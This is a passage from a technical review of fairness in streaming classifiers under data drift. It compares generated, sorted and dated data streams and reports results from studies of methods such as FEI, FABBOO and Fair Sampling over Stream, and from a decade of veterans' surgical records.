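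All methods should receive identical streams, so that a lucky order helps them equally. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), which concerns models that adapt while in use, does this on a small scale, comparing methods in pairs over ten runs with identical orderings. It corrects the significance tests for the number of comparisons. Settings also need care, because a researcher could tune a method to the stream used to test it. Cerqueira and colleagues recommend choosing a drift detector's settings on all the datasets except the one under test.

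The experiment should also include streams without race among the features, to test whether a method can handle real drift as well as covariate shift. *Controlled Permutations for Testing Adaptive Classifiers* (Žliobaitė, 2011) provides code that researchers could build on to alter the time, speed and shape of changes in a dataset.

When the data are sorted by race, the first group is judged by an untrained classifier, so its members may get worse decisions because they came early. A researcher could separate this effect from drift by first training every classifier on the same random sample, or by testing the finished classifiers on people held out from both streams. The classifier trained on sorted data would still do worse on those people if sorting had damaged what it learned, but not if sorting had only changed who came early.

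For each segment, the results should include how many men and women the classifier accepted and how many of them had high incomes. Those counts would show whether the classifier closes the gap by rejecting nearly everyone, and they would make kappa easy to check. All 240 runs on Adult would take only about 30 hours on one machine at the speed of the Hoeffding tree in the Aranyani experiments.

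## Drift made by generators and drift in dated records

Sorting a dataset changes the order in which people arrive, but not the people. A generator is a program that also invents the people, so researchers can decide when the population changes and how unequal the groups are. With dated records, researchers control neither and have to work out both from the data.

### Separate controls for drift and unfairness

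Iosifidis and colleagues lacked suitable stream data to test FEI, so they built a generator. It represents each applicant as a point on a plane and draws each combination of sex and label from its own Gaussian distribution, a cloud of points densest at the centre. The centres lie on a diagonal line: men with negative labels at (−2, −2), women with negative labels at (0.5, 0.5), women with positive labels at (2, 2) and men with positive labels at (2.5, 2.5).

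To create drift, the generator moves all four centres together up, down, left or right by a random distance of up to 2. Each cloud has a standard deviation of about 1.7 along each axis, so the largest move is slightly more than one standard deviation. This is real drift because the chance of a positive label changes for applicants whose features stay the same. After a move of two units to the right, for example, an applicant has the chance that someone two units to their left had before.

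To create unfairness, the generator changes how many people it draws from each cloud. If it normally draws $n$ from each and the label gap should be $s$, it draws only

$$x = n\,\frac{1-2s}{1+2s}$$

women with positive labels. It replaces the missing women with men, half of them with positive labels. The men's positive rate therefore stays at 50% while the women's falls to 50% minus $s$. With 1,000 applicants and a gap of 30 points, about 62 of 312 women have a positive label.

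The two controls work independently, but the second one changes more than the gap. At 30 points, women make up 31% of applicants instead of 50%. It also sets only the gap in the labels, and the gap in decisions can be very different. The table shows the decision gap, in percentage points, for the most accurate possible classifier. Negative values mean that women do better. (The calculation uses only the two printed coordinates. It also treats one covariance matrix, which isn't symmetric as it should be, as a misprint.)

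| Label gap | Decision gap if the classifier uses sex | Decision gap if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −16 |
| 15 | 25 | −7 |
| 30 | 43 | 1 |

The generator gives women with positive and negative labels similar features, so a classifier that uses sex rejects nearly all women once few of them have positive labels. A classifier that doesn't use sex accepts many women with negative labels, because their features are closer to those of successful applicants than unsuccessful men's features are. Even with no label gap, the best classifier that uses sex is right about 94% of men and only 70% of women, and neither control can change that.

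### What FEI did on the generated stream

Iosifidis and colleagues generated 200,000 applicants in 200 chunks, moved the centres at 20 random times and varied the label gap between 0 and 30 points. In the Adult dataset, read in file order in chunks of 1,000, the label gap varied only between 15 and 25 points, about as much as chance would produce.

Most of the uncorrected classifiers adapted to the moves and stayed accurate, but they discriminated, in some cases more than the labels did, as expected from the table. Massaging combined with the nearest-neighbour classifier gave the smallest gap, though it was slightly less accurate than the classifier alone. The nearest-neighbour classifier uses only the previous chunk, so it forgets old conditions within about 1,000 applicants. A Hoeffding tree, which doesn't forget, lost accuracy between chunks 77 and 90, when four moves happened close together.

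For most classifiers, starting again after every detected gap worked less well than updating the old model. Iosifidis and colleagues suggest that old knowledge helps when earlier conditions return. The generator may partly account for this benefit, since centres that move in random directions often come back near their earlier positions. Updating the old model might have helped less if the population had kept moving in one direction.

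The experiment varied its two controls at once, in a single stream, so the results can't separate the effect of the moves from that of the changing gap.

### FABBOO and the size of its window

In their tests of FABBOO, Iosifidis and colleagues generated three kinds of drift. In sudden drift, the means of the features jump once by a large amount. In gradual drift, which other researchers call incremental drift, the means move continuously in small steps. In recurring drift, they move gradually and then return to their original values. The researchers also varied the label gap over time to make the task harder.

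FABBOO sets the threshold for women using a window of recent women with positive labels. The table shows whether windows of different sizes still included people from before the change.

| Window size | Sudden drift | Gradual and recurring drift |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Dropped | Dropped |
| 1,000 or 2,000 | Kept | Dropped |
| 5,000 or 10,000 | Kept | Kept |

Smaller windows led to smaller cumulative parity gaps. Balanced accuracy hardly depended on window size, which Iosifidis and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of the generated data. They expect very small windows to reduce accuracy on real data.

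A window of 500 covers far more than 500 applicants, because only women with positive labels enter it. In Census, about one person in 77 is a high-earning woman, so filling the window would take roughly 38,000 people. Adult contains fewer than 1,800 such women, so the window of 2,000 in the main experiments never dropped anyone. A lender should choose the window size according to how often women with positive labels apply.

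### One million invented cases

Wang and colleagues tested Fair Sampling over Stream on one million generated cases with the same kind of shifting means. The method's parity gap was 4 points, compared with 8 for FAHT, 9 for FABBOO and 26 for C-SMOTE. Its balanced accuracy was 65%, slightly below the 67% of FABBOO and C-SMOTE.

Wang and colleagues also tracked how often each method beat their baseline of partly constant decisions. Fair Sampling over Stream did worse after a change and then recovered, while C-SMOTE declined more. But this score combines performance with fairness, so it doesn't show whether performance, fairness or both recovered. They don't report how many changes the stream contained or how large they were, although one of the main reasons to use a generator is to know this.

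They tried the same five window sizes as the FABBOO experiments and found that windows of 500 and 1,000 dropped outdated cases, while those above 2,000 did not. How they fixed the size is unclear, since their method normally uses ADWIN to set it.

### Which measures stay stable when base rates shift

Changing the label gap in the FEI generator produces exactly the kind of shift that *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* analyses. The share of positive labels changes within a group, but people with a given sex and label look the same as before, so a fixed classifier keeps its error rates. If it accepts a share $a$ of those who would repay and a share $b$ of those who would default, and a share $\pi$ of the group would repay, then

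$$\text{acceptance rate} = \pi a + (1-\pi)b, \qquad \text{share of accepted who repay} = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)b}$$

The table applies this to the lender from the earlier example, which accepts 80% of applicants who would repay and 10% of those who would default. The men's repayment rate stays at 60%.

| Women who would repay | Women accepted | Parity gap | Accepted women who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
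| 60% | 52% | 0 points | 92% |
| 40% | 38% | 14 points | 84% |
| 20% | 24% | 28 points | 67% |
| 10% | 17% | 35 points | 47% |

Equalized odds holds in every row. Statistical parity drifts in proportion to the repayment rate. Predictive parity, which requires accepted men and women to repay equally often, worsens at an increasing rate.

The paper also proves that a useful classifier can satisfy statistical parity both before and after such a shift only if

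$$(a_m-b_m)\,\Delta\pi_m = (a_w-b_w)\,\Delta\pi_w$$

where $m$ and $w$ stand for men and women and $\Delta\pi$ is the change in a group's repayment rate. For this lender, both rates would have to change by the same number of points. An economic shock that affects one group more than the other will therefore normally break parity.

The experimental results match the theory. On generated data, the equalized odds gap stayed near 3 points at every size of shift, while the parity gap rose from almost zero to more than 20 points. On Adult, the researchers resampled people to change each group's share of high earners. An unadjusted classifier had a parity gap of 14.9 points when the groups' shares were 20% and 25%, and 21.6 points when they were 8% and 45%.

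They also tested a correction that estimates the new shares from unlabelled data and then chooses a separate threshold for each group. It reduced these gaps to 0.4 and 0.6 points, and in the first case accuracy fell only from 85.5% to 85.0%. But on generated data, it raised the equalized odds gap from 2.9 to about 15 points. A lender that keeps moving its thresholds to restore parity therefore can't rely on equalized odds staying stable.

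### When retraining widens the gap

A classifier that adapts to the new population may also become less fair. In *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, Motta, Li and colleagues generated 2,000 loan applicants with two features, income and age. At first, income alone determined who got a loan, and age was unrelated to income. After the shift, older people tended to have lower incomes. The table shows three classifiers on the shifted data.

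| | Accuracy | Aged 40 or over, accepted | Under 40, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 91.5% | 36.1% | 72.3% |
| Retrained for accuracy | 100% | 25.3% | 78.6% |
| Chosen for parity | 71.8% | 45.4% | 43.7% |

Retraining removed all the errors but widened the gap from 36 to 53 points. Motta and colleagues describe the shift as a change in the correlation between income and age, but their formula for the labels changed too. After the shift, being older directly reduced an applicant's chance of a positive label. The retrained classifier matched the new labels exactly, so it had to learn this penalty. The wider gap reflects a real difference in risk if the new labels are fair, but if they come from prejudiced decisions, the retrained classifier has learned the prejudice.

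Larger drift doesn't necessarily cause more unfairness. In *Is It Still Fair?*, Deho, Bewong and colleagues (2025) compared four ordinary algorithms and seven fairness-aware ones under covariate shift, using five datasets and ten fairness measures. In several cases, drift made supposedly fair models seriously unfair. But neither the size nor the direction of the drift correlated with the size or direction of the resulting unfairness.

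One likely reason is that a fixed classifier changes its decisions only when people cross its threshold. The lender still accepts all the rich men if they get much richer, but it may accept many more women if those just below the threshold earn slightly more. A lender should measure the gap itself, because a detector that monitors only the features can raise an alarm when the gap is stable and miss a small shift that changes it.

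### Loan and police records in their own order

Two of the real datasets in the FABBOO experiments have what Iosifidis and colleagues call temporal characteristics, so the researchers didn't shuffle them. One contains 21,443 loans and the other 311,367 New York police records. The table gives the cumulative parity gap between men and women in percentage points, followed by balanced accuracy. OSBoost is ordinary boosting without a fairness correction.

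| | Generated stream | Loans | Police records |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSBoost | 8.0; 63.4% | 5.6; 68.7% | 0.8; 52.2% |
| FAHT | 8.3; 57.2% | −0.3; 65.6% | −0.1; 50.1% |
| FEI with massaging | 15.3; 62.4% | 52.1; 66.8% | 5.9; 57.0% |
| FABBOO | 0.2; 68.3% | 3.2; 66.9% | 0.0; 62.1% |

FABBOO did best on the generated stream, which contained five changes. It also had the smallest average parity gap over all nine datasets, 0.7 points compared with 6.3 for FAHT. Its largest gap was on the loans, where FAHT had a much smaller gap and slightly lower balanced accuracy. FAHT's tiny gap on the police records is less impressive, because giving everyone the same decision would leave no gap and still score 50% for balanced accuracy.

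These results don't show how the methods handled real drift, because Iosifidis and colleagues didn't shuffle the same records for comparison or measure how much the label gap changed over time. The loan data must also exclude applicants who were refused, since the label records whether the loan was repaid.

The police records raise a different problem, because the positive label is a felony. FABBOO treats women as the protected group and gives them more positive decisions when they receive fewer than men do. On these records, it therefore predicts felonies for more women, which does not benefit them.

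Wang and colleagues' results on the police data differ from these on both parity and recall. C-SMOTE had a parity gap of 34 points in their tests and −15 points in the FABBOO tests, so the direction also changed. Their parity measure averages over time differently, and they don't state whether the police records, or the bank marketing and consumer credit data they also used, were in date order.

### Ten years of surgical records

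The most detailed evidence on dated records comes from Davis and colleagues. They trained three models on operations at US veterans' hospitals in 2013 and evaluated them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The models predicted whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or get pneumonia within 30 days. The researchers left one version of each model unchanged and updated the other whenever ADWIN detected that its predicted risks were becoming less accurate across all patients.

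In 2013, the models were more accurate for women than for men. The table shows what happened to that difference.

| Outcome | Accuracy gap in 2013, women minus men | Original model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 12.5 points | Gap widened | Gap widened less |
| Readmission | 9.6 points | Gap widened | Gap returned to near its 2013 size |
| Pneumonia | 9.0 points | Gap widened | About the same as without updates |

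The accuracy gap between races widened only for pneumonia. The model was initially 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients than for White patients, but its accuracy then fell faster for Black patients, so the gap must have closed before it widened in the other direction. Updates improved accuracy for both groups but didn't close the new gap.

The pneumonia model's gap in reliability between men and women shrank because its predicted risks became less reliable for men and stayed about as reliable for women. Updating the model helped men more and restored the gap. A hospital that looked only at the gap would have preferred the model without the update, even though it had become worse for men.

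Davis and colleagues tested for trends at a 1% significance level and didn't correct for the number of tests. They call the study exploratory. The results are better evidence that gaps changed in a particular direction than of exactly how much they changed.

The study doesn't show whether regular retraining would preserve fairness, because its updates didn't follow a schedule and recalibrated the models instead of retraining them. Recalibration applies the same formula to every patient's predicted risk, so two patients with equal predicted risks still have equal risks afterwards, and an error that affects only Black patients can't be corrected this way. The updates were also rare, with two in ten years for the death model, four for the pneumonia model and six for the readmission model. According to Davis and colleagues, the American College of Surgeons retrains a related model twice a year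 but hasn't used fairness to decide when to update or to judge the results. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* raises the question of whether and when hospitals should pause a tool that becomes less fair, which is still a reasonable question when updates don't help.

### More than the base rates changed

The surgical records also test the theory about shifting base rates. If only the share of patients with complications had changed within each sex, each unchanged model would have kept its specificity, the share of patients without a complication whom it classifies correctly. But the specificity gap between women and men widened for all three outcomes, so the patients or the records about them must have changed too. For example, 5.9% of patients had hypertension with complications in 2013, and 10.5% did over the following ten years. A hospital that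 chose equalized odds because it is stable under shifting base rates would still have had to keep checking whether its model satisfied it.

Even 1.7 million records can be too few to measure some gaps. The study includes about 3,700 operations on women in an average quarter. Fewer than 1% of the women died, which leaves fewer than 37 deaths per quarter for estimating the share of deaths the model identified. In the 2013 test data, the 95% interval for the gap between men and women in that share ran from −22 to +22 percentage points. Davis and colleagues also had to leave racial groups other than Black and White out of the fairness analysis.

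Dated evidence on lending is more limited, since the credit-scoring study mentioned earlier included a simulated recession.

### Differences between places

Researchers can also get drift from real records by training a model on data from one place and testing it on data from another. Hulcelle and colleagues trained a model on California data from the 2021 American Community Survey to predict whether a family owns or rents its home, then tested it in other states. The survey is annual, so researchers could use it to follow one state over time. Comparing states doesn't replace this, because the differences between California's housing market and Iowa's may never appear as changes within either state.

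They also divided the COMPAS records by race to imitate drift, but split the two largest groups, which make up 86% of the records, equally between the training and test data. The main change was that the Hispanic share rose from about 6% to 14%, a much milder shift than in a race-sorted stream.

When their method detected harmful drift, it added synthetic cases and retrained the model, but this made almost no difference. On the survey data, accuracy stayed at 82.1% and their equal opportunity score rose from 0.989 to 0.990. On COMPAS, the fairness scores changed by no more than 0.02.

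### Generated, sorted and dated streams compared

| | Generated | Sorted | Dated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known change points | All of them | Where one group ends and the next begins | Only those with a known cause, such as the pandemic |
| Realistic change | Depends on the settings | Real people, artificial change | Real, for one place and period |
| Control over the gap | Direct for labels, indirect for decisions | Limited to gaps that exist between the sorted groups | None |
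| Repeatability | Any number of new streams | Many orders of the same people | One history |

A generated stream is best for finding out why a method fails. Researchers know the true probability of a positive label for every applicant, so they can compare a classifier with the best possible one at every moment, and they can change one setting at a time. But success on generated data doesn't show that a method will work for a lender, especially if the changes are much larger or more frequent than real ones. In the FEI stream, the population changed once every 10,000 applicants on average, and the label gap could range from 0 to 30 points. In the surgical records, which cover ten years and 1.7 million operations, the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3% and women's share of operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5%.

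Sorting real records keeps the complicated relations between people's features and labels, which four Gaussian distributions can't reproduce. Researchers can use a sorted stream to test whether a method depends on the order of arrival if they also run the method on shuffled data. The published race-sorted experiments didn't include the shuffled run. Real populations don't change by replacing one race with another, so researchers can't use a sorted stream to estimate how much fairness drift a lender should expect.

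Only dated records can show that, but they can't show what caused a change, because policies, patients and record-keeping often change together. Researchers can resample people within each quarter to estimate uncertainty, as Davis and colleagues did, but they can't change one event, such as the pandemic, and observe the decade again. Privacy also makes such studies harder to repeat. The surgical data aren't public, although the code is.

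A more useful test would take the size and speed of changes from dated records and recreate them by resampling data on real people, as the base-rate experiments did with Adult. For the surgical data, researchers could raise women's share from 7.6% to 11.5% in small steps while holding everything else constant, then separately lower the readmission rate. If neither change reproduced the wider specificity gap, they would have reason to look for another cause, such as changes in how hospitals record illnesses.
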